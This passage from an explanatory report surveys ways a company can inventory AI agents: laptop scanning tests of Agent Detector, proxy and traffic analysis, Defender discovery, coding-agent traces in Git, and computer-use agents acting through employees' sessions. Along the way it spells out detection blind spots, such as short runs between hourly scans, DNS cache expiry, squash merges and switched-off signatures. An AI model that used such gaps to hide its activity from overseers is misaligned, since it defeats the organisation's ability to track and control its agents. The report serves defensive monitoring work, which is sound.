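The second step is the most fragile. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses reserved for its service, and a connection to that range is good evidence by itself. Many other suppliers use content-delivery networks, whose servers also carry traffic for unrelated websites. For these suppliers, Agent Detector checks the DNS cache, a temporary list of the names Windows has recently looked up and the addresses it received. A match there gives a low-confidence finding, which Agent Detector treats as a detection only if the process also has a shell.

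The rule is narrower than Canale and Soulis's definition of an agent. An agent can edit files or call web services from within its own process, without starting a shell. The email agent from the first section could work this way, since it only needs to call other systems to look up orders and change an address. Agent Detector would then report at most that a program was using a model.

The rule is also too broad, because it matches some fixed workflows. Suppose a workflow sends a document to a model for labelling and then always runs the same command to file it. The workflow connects to a known model service and starts a shell, so it meets both conditions, although the model's output doesn't affect which command runs. Checking the identity of the remote service distinguishes an agent from a program that connects to a package index, but not from a fixed workflow that uses the same model.

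### What the bench found

Canale and Soulis ran their tests on one Windows 11 laptop, using 12 synthetic agents written in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. Every five seconds, most of the agents contacted a real model service and sent a harmless command to a shell. They used an invalid key, so the service refused their requests without charge. One agent used a local server in place of a remote model, one controlled a browser, and one was active only intermittently.

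The bench also included three AI components that aren't agents: a model library, an MCP server and a program without tools. The nine benign workloads were:

- three behavioural twins, which ran the agents' own scripts against services that are not models
- five common developer jobs, including `npm install` and a software build
- a loop of commands for Git, the version-control program, that had inherited a setting containing a model's address

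Each program had eight seconds to settle, and the detectors then monitored it for 24 seconds. Agent Detector scanned three times in that period, while the simpler detectors checked about once a second. Canale and Soulis ran every test five times with standard user rights and five times as administrator, and counted a program as flagged if a detector detected it in most of the five runs.

One of the simpler detectors searched for the names of known programs. Another, the interpreter rule, flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted connection and had started a shell. The any-process rule applied the same test to every program. The results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, were as follows:

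| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 (0.00–0.26) |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 (0.39–0.91) | 0.75 (0.43–0.95) |
| Any-process rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 (0.42–0.92) | 0.83 (0.52–0.98) |
| Agent Detector, standard user | 12 | 0 | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) |
| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 | 0 | 1.00 (0.72–1.00) | 0.92 (0.62–1.00) |

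As expected, both behavioural rules flagged all three twins. They also flagged `npm install`, but missed the agent that used a local model and the one that controlled a browser. On the researcher's workstation, the any-process rule correctly flagged Claude Code, but it also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer, the program that displays folders and the taskbar. The search for known names found nothing on the bench because none of the synthetic agents had a product name.

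Canale and Soulis tested three more agents separately, and Agent Detector missed all of them. One reached its model through an intermediary that isn't in the catalogue, one ran for five seconds and ended before the scan, and one ran inside a virtual machine. Including these agents in the main set would have made recall 12 out of 15, or 80 per cent.

### How far to trust the scores

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the perfect scores overstate Agent Detector's accuracy, partly because they had corrected it after seeing its mistakes on the same bench. An early version flagged the loop of Git commands because it treated any process that carried a model's address as connected to a model. A developer may well set that address to reach the company's model gateway, and every interpreter that ran a command on that laptop would then have looked like an agent. The next version missed all four agents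 whose suppliers use shared networks, because of an error in how it searched the DNS cache. The final version fixed both problems, but the fixes were based on results from five of the 21 programs used to calculate precision and recall.

The majority rule also hides some misses. Run as a standard user, Agent Detector caught ten of the agents in all five runs and the other two in three runs each, making 56 of a possible 60 detections, or 93 per cent. Run as administrator, it missed the intermittent agent every time because of the timing of the scans, as both the scans and the agent's pauses followed a regular schedule.

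The results also depend on what counts as a detection. Agent Detector found the intermittent agent and the one that drove a browser only from their connections to a model, which aren't evidence that they could act on anything. It found the program without tools in the same way. If a detection had to include evidence of a shell, recall would be 10 out of 12, the same as for the any-process rule. Canale and Soulis also leave the three AI components out of their precision figure, although Agent Detector flagged all of them. For a company that wants to list only agents, these are false positives, and precision on this bench was 12 out of 15, or 80 per cent. The scanner gives the MCP server and the model library their own labels, so an analyst could easily set those two aside.

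Nine benign workloads are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Even if they were a random sample of the company's programs and none raised an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In the previous section's example, a detector needed a rate of about 0.1 per cent to reach 90 per cent precision. To show that a detector achieves that rate, a tester would need to run about 3,000 benign workloads without a false alarm.

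The bench also has no fixed workflow that calls a model and then runs a command. The synthetic agents are close to being such workflows, because they repeat the same steps whatever the model service returns. This is reasonable for testing what a scanner can detect, but it means Agent Detector would probably flag a real fixed workflow with the same connections and processes. A company with many of these workflows could get a lot of false alarms.

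The difference between Agent Detector's results on the twins and those of the behavioural rules is still convincing, because it follows from how the detectors work. The twins differ from the agents only in the service they contact, which Agent Detector checks and the behavioural rules ignore.

### Scans that come at the wrong moment

The main tests began seconds after each agent started, but Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector to scan a company's laptops once an hour. They ran two more experiments to see how much the timing matters.

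In one test, they ran the intermittent agent for about seven minutes. It called a model every ten seconds, closed the connection after five seconds, and started a short-lived shell for each call. They scanned it 40 times at random intervals. Agent Detector reported the agent in 15 scans, or 38 per cent (95 per cent interval, 23 to 54 per cent). It detected the connection and a shell together in only four scans.

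The other experiment measured how long the DNS cache remains useful. For each of four suppliers that use shared networks, a synthetic agent opened one connection and kept it open for six minutes. Canale and Soulis scanned every 15 seconds and ran the experiment three times. All 12 agents stayed connected to the end, but Agent Detector couldn't link any connection to its supplier after 295 seconds, because the names had left the cache. The link lasted two to five minutes for Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq. For OpenAI, it lasted 55 seconds in one run and ten seconds in another, and the scanner never linked the connection to OpenAI in the third.

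An agent that holds a single connection open all day is harder to identify than one that reconnects often, because each new connection usually puts the name back in the cache. When the agents closed their connections after each call, Agent Detector identified the supplier in 25 of the 31 scans that found an agent connected. The cached name isn't needed when an address is reserved for one supplier.

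The scan results make it possible to estimate what an hourly scan would find. Suppose that the intermittent agent is active for a whole eight-hour day, that each scan has a 15 in 40 chance of seeing it, and that the scans are independent. The chance that at least one of the eight scans finds it is:

1 − (1 − 15/40)⁸ ≈ 0.98

If the agent is active for only ten minutes, an hourly scan has a one in six chance of falling within that time. The chance of finding it is then 1/6 × 15/40, or about 6 per cent. The same method gives estimates for other cases:

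| When the agent is active | Supplier with reserved addresses | Supplier on a shared network |
|---|---|---|
| All day, for one day | 98% | 57% |
| Ten minutes, once | 6% | 2% |
| Ten minutes a day, for 20 working days | 72% | 29% |

The column for shared networks uses the four scans out of 40 that detected both a connection and a shell, because the scanner needs both on a shared network. Its figures are probably optimistic because they assume the supplier's name is still in the cache.

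These estimates are rough because they come from one synthetic agent. The range of 23 to 54 per cent for a single scan gives 88 to nearly 100 per cent for the all-day case. The estimates also assume that scans are independent, which the administrator runs cast doubt on. A daily job that starts just after the hourly scan and finishes before the next one could go undetected for months. Adding a random delay to each scan would make this much less likely.

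Scanning more often would help further, and it seems to take little processor time. A scan took about 0.15 seconds and used 0.4 seconds of processor time, spread over several cores, so one scan a minute would use a little over three minutes of it in an eight-hour day. On the same assumptions, ten scans would find the ten-minute agent about 99 per cent of the time when its supplier has reserved addresses. Scans a minute apart are less likely to be independent, so the true figure may be lower, but it would still be a large improvement over 6 per cent.

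### Continuous records

A company can avoid the gaps between scans by recording events as they happen. According to Canale and Soulis, Microsoft's Sysmon, a monitoring tool for Windows, logs each new process and network connection. It can also log each domain name a process looks up. Endpoint detection and response products, which many companies already use against malware, keep similar records.

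With these records, a security team could search for any process that looked up the name of a model service and then started a shell. This is essentially Agent Detector's rule, but the records remain after the name has left the DNS cache and the process has ended, so the search should catch the agent that ran for five seconds. It would still miss agents whose model service isn't on the list, and would still flag fixed workflows that call a model and run a command. The records also don't show which agents are installed but unused, or how agents are configured.

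Canale and Soulis didn't test this method, so there are no precision or recall figures for it. They note that it needs a system that can collect and store a large volume of events. A company that already has one could easily try the rule on last month's data to get an early idea of the number of false alarms.

They also compare the main methods by design. Their assessment, which concerns what each method can see in principle, includes the following:

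| Method | Home-made agents | Local models | Laptops outside the company network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Detector | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Rules on continuous records | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Proxy logs | Partly | No | Partly |
| Encrypted-traffic analysis | Partly | No | No |
| Microsoft Defender's agent discovery | No | Partly | Yes |

### Proxy logs and encrypted traffic

Many companies send employees' web traffic through a proxy, a server that records which services they contact. Products for discovering unapproved cloud services compare these records with a catalogue of known services. Canale and Soulis report that the catalogue in Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps has more than 31,000 entries, including model suppliers and MCP servers. The product can't find a service that isn't listed.

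A proxy works well for chatbots that employees open in a browser, and Agent Detector is designed to leave browser traffic to it. It is less useful for agents because it doesn't record which program made a connection. If an approved expenses tool and an unapproved script on the same laptop both call OpenAI, their log entries can look alike. A model that runs on the laptop produces no outside traffic. Laptops are also often used outside the office, where the proxy records their traffic only if they run software that redirects it. But a proxy can record traffic from a virtual machine, which a scanner on the host computer can't inspect.

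Encryption may make these logs less informative. Encrypted Client Hello, a standard from March 2026, hides the server's name at the start of a connection. Canale and Soulis add that an observer may still be able to identify the server from its address or from DNS queries.

Encrypted-traffic analysis uses the size and timing of data packets without decrypting them. Canale and Soulis cite high scores from other researchers' work. AgentPrint achieved an F1 score of 0.866 in identifying which agent had produced a sample of traffic, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. On a larger benchmark, traffic analysis identified the model behind the traffic with 97.7 per cent balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for each model.

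The behavioural-twin argument doesn't rule out features like these, so the results are encouraging for building better behavioural detectors. But they measure how well a system tells agents or models apart, and a company first needs to separate agents from backup jobs and software updates. The scores don't show how many false alarms that would cause. The method also requires equipment on the network path and trained models, and it produces a probability without identifying a process or user.

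Traffic analysis can also reveal more than an employer ought to know. Canale and Soulis cite one attack that reconstructed 27 per cent of an assistant's encrypted responses and inferred the topic of 53 per cent. An inventory only needs to record that an employee uses an agent, not what she asked it.

### Microsoft Defender and other searches for named agents

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint looks for AI agents that are on a list. In May 2026, Microsoft announced discovery for OpenClaw only, with GitHub Copilot's command-line agent and Claude Code to follow. It later put the total at more than 20 agents on Windows and macOS. In October it added 35 more, for a total of 60, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026).

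Microsoft's documentation for the preview version lists command-line agents, desktop applications, code editors and editor extensions. Canale and Soulis quote a more recent version, in which Defender identifies an agent when it observes the agent's process running. They found no description of how to detect agents that aren't products. A script that appears only as `python.exe` would therefore be missing from the inventory, even if Microsoft added more products to the list.

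A company that already uses Defender can look for the products on the list with little effort. Microsoft requires a Plan 2 licence and Windows devices that are enrolled in Defender for Endpoint and run Defender Antivirus in active mode. Discovery then starts automatically. In the preview, discovery supported only inventory and investigation, not alerts. In *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, an analyst's report from June, Miller (2026) described Defender's added protection as covering a "narrow but important range" of agents.

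Defender can also help show what an agent could reach. Microsoft provides sample queries that link an agent to its device, the device to the users whose credentials are on it, and those users to sensitive systems. If two employees have Claude Code and only one of them can open the payroll database, a security team could use such a query to identify that employee's installation and review it first. The query shows only that a path to the database exists, so the team would still have to check whether the agent has used it.

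Other vendors also search for known products. Cisco's *AI Discovery* describes a scanner that checks the usual folders of agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor for settings files and programs, and looks at running processes. GitGuardian's *AI agents and MCP inventory* covers installed agents, the MCP servers they are configured to use, and the data and tools those servers can access.

General software inventories have a related weakness. According to ServiceNow's *Running process-based discovery*, a scan of the standard program folders can miss portable applications and tools that employees install in their own folders, so ServiceNow's product also checks where running programs are stored. Its coverage depends on the scanner's privileges. ServiceNow's *Running process-based discovery platform coverage and properties* states that full coverage on Windows requires the Local System account,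 and that on Linux the scanner by default detects only its own account's processes. Canale and Soulis similarly found that a Windows scan with standard user rights couldn't inspect other users' processes or read the system's record of past programs, so an empty report from such a scan doesn't mean that a laptop has no agents.

None of these vendors appears to have published precision or recall figures for finding agents on real company laptops. A buyer can run a small test with a few laptops and four programs: a well-known coding agent, a home-made agent, a non-agent twin of the home-made agent, and a fixed workflow that calls a model and then runs a command. The scanner should report the two agents and ignore the other two programs. Each program should run for a full day on some laptops and for ten minutes on others, because a scanner that finds an agent during a demonstration may miss it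 in normal use.

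## Traces of coding agents across code repositories

A coding agent that runs for ten minutes may finish before the hourly scan, and one that runs on a supplier's servers never appears on a laptop. But if a team wants to keep the code either agent writes, it has to put that code in a repository. Most software teams use Git, which stores each set of changes as a commit with an author, a date and a message. Many coding agents leave their name in this record, so a company can find out months later that somebody used one.

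### Four kinds of trace

Khosravani and Mockus divide the traces into four types. Here is the same small change to a payroll program, as four different agents might leave it:

```
BOT ACCOUNT
author:   openhands-agent
message:  Round tax to the nearest penny

MESSAGE SIGNATURE
author:   Priya Shah
message:  Round tax to the nearest penny
          Co-authored-by: Claude

NAME SUFFIX
author:   Priya Shah (aider)
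message:  Round tax to the nearest penny

CONFIGURATION FILE ONLY
author:   Priya Shah
message:  Round tax to the nearest penny
          (the repository contains copilot-instructions.md)
```

OpenHands commits under its own account. Claude Code usually leaves the developer as the author and adds a line to the commit message naming Claude as co-author. Aider adds a suffix to the developer's name. If an agent leaves none of these marks, the commit looks entirely human, and the only sign of the agent is a settings or instructions file in the repository. GitHub Copilot reads `copilot-instructions.md`, Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, and many agents read `AGENTS.md`.

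Pull requests also contain traces of agents. A pull request is a proposal to merge commits from a branch, a separate line of work, into the main version of the code. Codex normally starts its branch names with `codex/`, and some agents attach a label to the request.

One agent can leave several of these traces, and suppliers change them often. Cursor, for example, moved its instructions from a single file to a folder. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding-agent adoption on GitHub, used 196 search patterns for 63 agents. A company that writes its own patterns will have to keep revising them.

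### A census of public repositories

Khosravani and Mockus searched World of Code, a research archive of more than 180 million public repositories from GitHub, GitLab and other sites. They used three snapshots, from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, and checked 495 results by hand.

Searches of the October 2025 snapshot found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching for its bot account found 28,154 of them, or 3.3 per cent. Searching for signatures in commit messages found more than 99 per cent, including 21,971 of the commits found through the bot account.

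A search that finds one agent can miss another. In the December 2024 snapshot, only four projects had a configuration file for Aider, but searching for its suffix on authors' names found 355 developers and 25,215 commits. Copilot had configuration files in 92,276 projects, but hardly any commits named it. Copilot's cloud agent, which commits under its own account, was only just appearing at the time. A company doesn't know in advance which agents its developers use, so it has to run all the searches.

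The 3.3 per cent is a share of only the commits that Khosravani and Mockus detected. Nobody knows how many commits Claude Code helped to write in total, because a developer can switch off the co-author line, or review the agent's work and commit it under their own name, and neither search finds such commits. Khosravani and Mockus therefore treat 850,157 as a lower bound. The true number could be much larger. In the same month, a search of GitHub's website for Claude's address in commits returned about 2.7 million matches, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), although that count is approximate and may include false matches.

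### How often a match is right

The hand labels give the precision of each method. A file counts as a correct match if it really configures a coding agent. The brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Method | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 100% (96.0–100) | 100% (96.0–100) |
| Message signature | 75.0% (64.5–83.2) | 90.5% (83.0–94.9) |
| Name suffix | 78.9% (63.7–88.9) | 86.8% (72.7–94.2) |
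| Configuration file | Not measured | 92.0% (81.2–96.8) |

Searching for bot accounts is the most reliable way to find agents because it compares an account's address with known bot addresses. Searching for agents' names is less reliable, partly because some developers are called Claude.

The 75 per cent precision weakens the claim that 850,157 is a lower bound, since some of those commits may be false matches. That figure covers several agents together, so the precision for Claude Code alone could be higher or lower. If a quarter of the message matches for Claude Code were wrong, the total would fall to about 640,000 commits, and the bot-account search would still find only 4.4 per cent of them.

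A poor search pattern can miss most of an agent's commits, which can do more damage than false matches. Khosravani and Mockus's first search for Replit, another coding agent, matched four commits in the October 2025 snapshot, and only one was genuine. After they added a second phrase that Replit writes in its messages, the count rose to 312,705. Their census also lists no commits by Cursor, whereas Robbes and colleagues found about 40,700 on GitHub that carried the address of Cursor's agent. If a company's search returns nothing for a popular agent, somebody should make a test commit with that agent and check what traces it leaves.

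Robbes and colleagues report much better precision for their own patterns. They checked about 400 each of commits, files and pull requests, and judged only eight commits and one pull request to be clearly false matches. However, they drew the samples from projects that had both agent files and agent commits, where any match is likely to be right. A search of every repository in a company would probably produce a larger share of false matches.

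### Different agents in commits and pull requests

A search of commits can miss an agent that is very common in pull requests. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, collected 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents from 116,211 GitHub repositories. The requests date from December 2024 to July 2025. Khosravani and Mockus compared them with the commits in their October 2025 snapshot:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
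|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex has by far the most pull requests but almost no commits, while Claude Code has the fewest pull requests but very many commits. Much of this difference comes from how people use the two agents. A developer can give Codex a task to carry out in the cloud on its own branch, and the result arrives as a pull request. Codex doesn't sign its commits. Teams often accept the request with a squash merge, which combines the branch's commits into one new commit and can remove any sign of the agent. The branch name remains with the pull request, but a search of the main branch's history won't find it.

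Claude Code usually works on the developer's own machine and commits directly, adding a line that names it as co-author. According to Robbes and colleagues, its standard workflow didn't include pull requests until 29 September 2025. The AIDev data end two months before that, which partly explains Claude Code's low count there. The count of 843 for Codex also depends on a narrow search pattern. Khosravani and Mockus accepted only two exact phrases because a broader search for "codex" had matched unrelated projects.

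Counting by repository shows the same split. Over the months that AIDev covers, the commit search found Claude Code in 7,102 repositories, and AIDev missed 79 per cent of them. AIDev lists 84,704 repositories with pull requests by Codex, and the commit search found Codex in 37 of those.

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Copilot and Devin open pull requests through their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who started them. A search for bot accounts alone would miss requests from the last three agents, which opened 91 per cent of those in the AIDev dataset. To identify these requests, AIDev also uses labels and data in the commits, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

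An agent's apparent purpose also depends on whether it is judged by pull requests or commits. Khosravani and Mockus could compare the two for Devin, which appears often in both. New features made up 45 per cent of its classified pull requests but 21 per cent of its classified commits, while fixes made up 27 per cent of the pull requests and 46 per cent of the commits. A company that fills in the "purpose" field of its inventory from commits alone could easily list Devin as a tool for fixes.

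Robbes and colleagues link pull request records to commit records. When a branch name or label shows that a pull request came from an agent, they mark the request author's commits as AI-assisted and trace them into the main version, even after a squash merge. This recovers much of Codex's work but also overcounts, because the developer may have written some of those commits without the agent.

### Why a configuration file shows adoption but not use

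A `CLAUDE.md` file in a repository shows that somebody prepared the project for Claude Code, but not that the agent has done any work there. An engineer might try Claude Code for an afternoon, commit the file and never use the agent again. The file stays in the repository until somebody deletes it.

Khosravani and Mockus measured how often projects with a Claude configuration file also have commits attributed to Claude. In the April 2026 snapshot, 21,078 projects had the file, and 13,407 of them (63.6 per cent) also had at least one commit with a Claude signature or account. The other 7,671 may include abandoned trials, but also projects where developers use Claude Code every day and commit the results themselves. So at least 63.6 per cent of projects with the file had active use, provided the matches are genuine.

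Other studies found similar shares. Robbes and colleagues found agent commits in 61 per cent of projects with signs of agent files. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 1,219 of 2,168 repositories with such files (56 per cent) had agent commits in 2025. All three studies depend on signatures that developers can switch off, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared undercount.

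The absence of an agent file is also weak evidence that a project doesn't use agents. Developers can list files in `.gitignore`, which tells Git to leave them out of the repository. Robbes and colleagues found 2,606 projects where the only sign of an agent file was its name in `.gitignore`. Other developers keep their agent settings in a separate repository.

File names are also becoming less useful for identifying a particular product. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` in the main folder of 6,006. A search for `CLAUDE.md` alone would have missed the 2,566 (43 per cent) that had only `AGENTS.md`. Codex introduced `AGENTS.md`, but dozens of agents now read it, including Claude Code since September 2026. The file therefore shows that a project has prepared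 for some coding agent, but not which one.

An instruction file's edit history can help show whether developers use the agent. Zarzycki found that 82 per cent of projects had edited their instructions after creating them. A file that developers changed last week is better evidence of use than one that nobody has changed for a year, although people can also edit instructions for an agent they rarely run.

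### Estimates for GitHub as a whole

Robbes and colleagues used files, commits and pull requests to estimate how many GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. Of 128,018 projects, 15,467 had an agent file or mentioned one in `.gitignore`. Another 12,951 had neither but did have agent activity in their commits. This gave an estimate of 28,418 projects using agents, or 22.2 per cent.

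Their higher estimate allows for projects that show no trace at all. Only 61 per cent of the projects with files had visible agent commits. If the same is true of adopters without files, the 12,951 are 61 per cent of a larger group:

12,951 / 0.6103 ≈ 21,220

Adding the 15,467 projects with agent files gives about 36,687 projects, or 28.7 per cent. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation. The true figure could be higher, because developers who keep agent files out of a repository may also be more likely to switch off signatures. It could also be lower, since some projects with agent files may have stopped using agents.

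*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, repeated the analysis in April 2026 and found that adoption in these older projects had risen to 26 to 33 per cent. Among 12,794 projects created since late August 2025, adoption was 72 to 76 per cent.

The census gives a far lower rate, mainly because it covers different projects. Khosravani and Mockus found agent commits in 315,426 projects in the April 2026 snapshot, or about 0.2 per cent of the 180 million total. World of Code includes many copies and dormant projects. Robbes and colleagues included only projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and projects in their original sample also had to be recently active. Zarzycki looked for just two file names in repositories with at least 1,000 stars and found an adoption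 rate of 26.3 per cent.

None of these rates is a good estimate for a particular company, because adoption varies widely between organisations. Robbes and colleagues found signs of agent files in 2.3 per cent of HashiCorp's public repositories and 25.8 per cent of Microsoft's. They think use is probably higher in industry than in open source, because employers pay for the subscriptions.

### What a company can do in its own repositories

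The same patterns work in a private repository, and the company has powers that researchers on GitHub don't have. It decides who gets an account, what a commit must contain and how long to keep its logs:

| Record | What the company can do | What it will still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Give each cloud agent its own account, with a named owner | Agents that act through a developer's account |
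| Commit messages | Require a line that names any agent used | Work that a developer commits without the line |
| Pull requests | Keep branch names, labels and the original commits | Changes that go straight into the main version |
| Build logs | Record every agent that the build system starts | Agents on laptops or on a supplier's servers |
| Configuration files | Search every repository, including `.gitignore` | Settings that stay on a laptop |

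Requiring commit messages to identify the agent takes little effort, and most developers would need to do nothing if the agent adds the line itself. The company should first check whether its teams have told their agents to leave it out. A text search can find these instructions, as well as the option in Claude Code's settings file that switches the signature off. Zarzycki used a language model to classify the rules in instruction files. Among files with rules about commit messages, 7.4 per cent prohibited any mention of AI and 3.5 per cent required it.

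Even if a rule requires developers to add a line disclosing agent use, a missing line could mean that no agent took part, that the developer forgot to add it, or that she copied the code from an agent on her personal account. Git records what went into the repository and under which name, but not how the developer produced it.

Build logs can provide stronger evidence than a configuration file. A build system compiles and tests the code after each change, and some teams also use it to run an agent, for example to review every pull request. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics* includes files that start Claude Code or Copilot this way in its list of patterns. Such a file shows that a team set up the job, while the log should record each run, even if the agent changed nothing.

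A company can also estimate recall, which researchers can't do for GitHub as a whole. Suppose a supplier's billing records show that 200 developers used Claude Code last month, and 120 of them appear in commits with its signature. The commit search then found 60 per cent of the known users. This is recall only among accounts the company pays for, because personal subscriptions won't appear in the billing records. The overlap between the two lists can also help to estimate how many users both miss.

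Some work by coding agents never reaches a repository. A developer might ask an agent to search a server's logs or explain an old program, and an analyst might use one to query the customer database. The agent has the same access as when it writes code, but it leaves no commit. Repository records therefore can't replace a scan of laptops, even for finding coding agents.

### Software that an agent edits is usually not an agent

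Khosravani and Mockus found Copilot instructions in the repository of the .NET runtime, which runs programs written in C# and related languages and has a history of about 24 years. They also found them in Qt's copy of Chromium, the code behind many web browsers. Neither program is an AI agent, although a coding agent may help maintain it.

Developers who build agents also tend to use coding agents. Robbes and colleagues found traces of coding agents in 35 to 80 per cent of projects on topics such as agents and MCP, compared with about 22 per cent of projects overall. That difference is far too small to identify agents. In the earlier example of a company with 100,000 programs, of which 1,000 are agents, assume each program has its own repository. If traces appear in 80 per cent of the agents' repositories and 22 per cent of the others, a search for traces will flag 800 agents and 21,780 ordinary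 programs, a precision of 3.5 per cent. It will also miss 200 agents.

A match in a repository should therefore lead to an inventory entry for the coding agent that lists the developer as its user and the repository as something it can change. Jobs that start an agent from the build system need their own entries. They run without a developer present, often with the build system's access to passwords and servers, and the person who set one up may have left the company.

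## Agents that operate a screen or browser

Many agents only fill in forms, so they never use a repository. A computer-use agent can enter invoices or update customer records through the same screens as an employee, and the application often attributes the work to the employee.

### How a model fills in a form

Suppose Tom, an accounts clerk, asks an agent to enter a £480 invoice from Northgate Paper in the company's web-based accounts system. He has already signed in. The agent runs the usual loop, with a new view of the page as the result of each action:

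1. The agent's program sends the model the goal and the current view of the page.
2. The model chooses to click on "New invoice".
3. The program performs the click and sends back a view of the empty form that appears.
4. The model chooses to type "Northgate Paper" in the supplier field, and so on until it has saved the invoice.

Some agents send the model a screenshot, some send the page's structure (the browser's internal tree of headings, fields and buttons), and some send both (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026, *FP-Agent*). The agent then usually performs the chosen action through a browser automation framework, such as Playwright, or a control interface built into Chrome.

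### The same clicks from a fixed script

Companies automated this kind of work long before language models. Robotic process automation (RPA) software clicks and types in a sequence that a person set in advance. Here are simplified versions of both programs:

```
FIXED SCRIPT
for each invoice in todays_invoices:
    click "New invoice"
    type invoice.supplier into "Supplier"
    type invoice.amount into "Amount"
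    click "Save"

COMPUTER-USE AGENT
goal = "Enter today's invoices"
repeat:
    view = capture_page()
    action = model(goal, history, view)
    if action is "finished": stop
    perform(action)
    add view and action to history
```

For the Northgate invoice, both programs can make the same clicks, and the accounts system records that Tom created the invoice. The difference matters when something unexpected happens. If Northgate isn't on the list of suppliers, the script fails unless somebody wrote a step for that case. The agent might choose a supplier with a similar name or create a new one.

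Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, built a script and an agent for the same real task, downloading breast-scan reports from a laboratory's web portal for a doctor in Brazil. Both signed in with the doctor's own credentials, with her permission. They processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart:

| | Fixed script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
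| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |
| Reports missed, of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong or duplicate downloads | 5 | 11 |

Both programs logged in every time and found every patient registered with the laboratory. Schulz and colleagues ran them on rented cloud servers, so a scan of the doctor's computer would have detected neither. The agent was much slower, but a long session doesn't identify an agent, because a person might also take several minutes.

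The agent also contained a lot of ordinary code. It used the same date and keyword filters as the script, and a fixed download tool saved each report. The model chose only how to move around the portal. That is enough to make the program an agent, but someone who read only the filters and the download tool could easily mistake it for a script.

RPA products are becoming mixed in the same way. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many established platforms now offer blocks that call an agent, for example to draft a reply to a customer or send a message to the right employee. A company therefore can't classify an automation by the product that runs it, but it can ask the RPA team for a list of automations and check which contain an agent block or a model call.

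### Where the agent runs

The place where an agent runs determines what a scan of the employee's laptop can find:

| Where the agent runs | Examples | What a laptop scan can find |
|---|---|---|
| In a program on the laptop | Browser Use, Skyvern | The program and its process |
| In a browser with built-in AI, or an extension | Atlas, Comet, Claude for Chrome | The installed browser or extension |
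| On a supplier's remote machine | ChatGPT Agent, Manus | No trace of the agent itself |

When an employee signs in to a web application, the application gives the browser a session cookie and treats later requests with that cookie as the employee's. An agent in the same browser sends the same cookie. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls it "nearly impossible" to distinguish such agents' actions from the user's.

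Process records may also fail to reveal an agent that operates a browser, because it can control the browser through a direct channel between two processes, without starting a shell. In Canale and Soulis's laptop tests, both behavioural rules missed the agent that drove a browser. If the agent is inside the browser, a scanner has to recognise the browser or extension by name.

A remote agent needs its own signed-in session, which Tom might start by entering his password in the supplier's remote browser. The accounts system still records the user as Tom, but the session comes from an unfamiliar machine. In tests by Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, Manus ran on Linux in about 97 per cent of trials and set its clock to universal time, while ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. If all the company's clerks use standard Windows laptops, a Linux session in Tom's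 name would stand out. The company can also refuse sign-ins from machines it doesn't manage, which should keep most remote agents out of the accounts system.

### Automation flags, installed software and supplier logs

Browser automation frameworks often set a property called `navigator.webdriver` to true, and any web page can read it. *A Whole New World* (2025) lists this flag among the traces agents leave, and adds that a page can also test for the identifier of an agent's browser extension. But the flag shows only that software controls the browser, and that software can be a fixed Playwright script. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) leaves such flags out of its search for reliable signals because they are easy to fake.

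Network fingerprints, which are patterns in how a program opens an encrypted connection and arranges its requests, have a similar weakness. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) found that scripts and agents had identical fingerprints if they used the same browser tool, and that ordinary Chrome matched several of the automated set-ups.

Combining more layers of data can improve detection. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) recorded network data, request headers and browser properties from six web agents visiting test websites. The researchers could tell all six agents from people and from one another, and features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect. However, their baseline for people came from their own computers, whose browsers vary much less than those of a large workforce.

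Installed software is easier to check, because a company can list the browsers and extensions on the laptops it manages and see which employees have an agent available. The list doesn't show whether they use the agent, since an employee may have the Comet browser installed and only read web pages with it. It also omits agents that run remotely or on personal computers.

If the company pays for a business account, the supplier's administration logs may show who used an agent and when. This is especially useful for remote agents. The level of detail depends on the supplier and the subscription, and the company can't see an employee's personal account.

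### Telling agents from people

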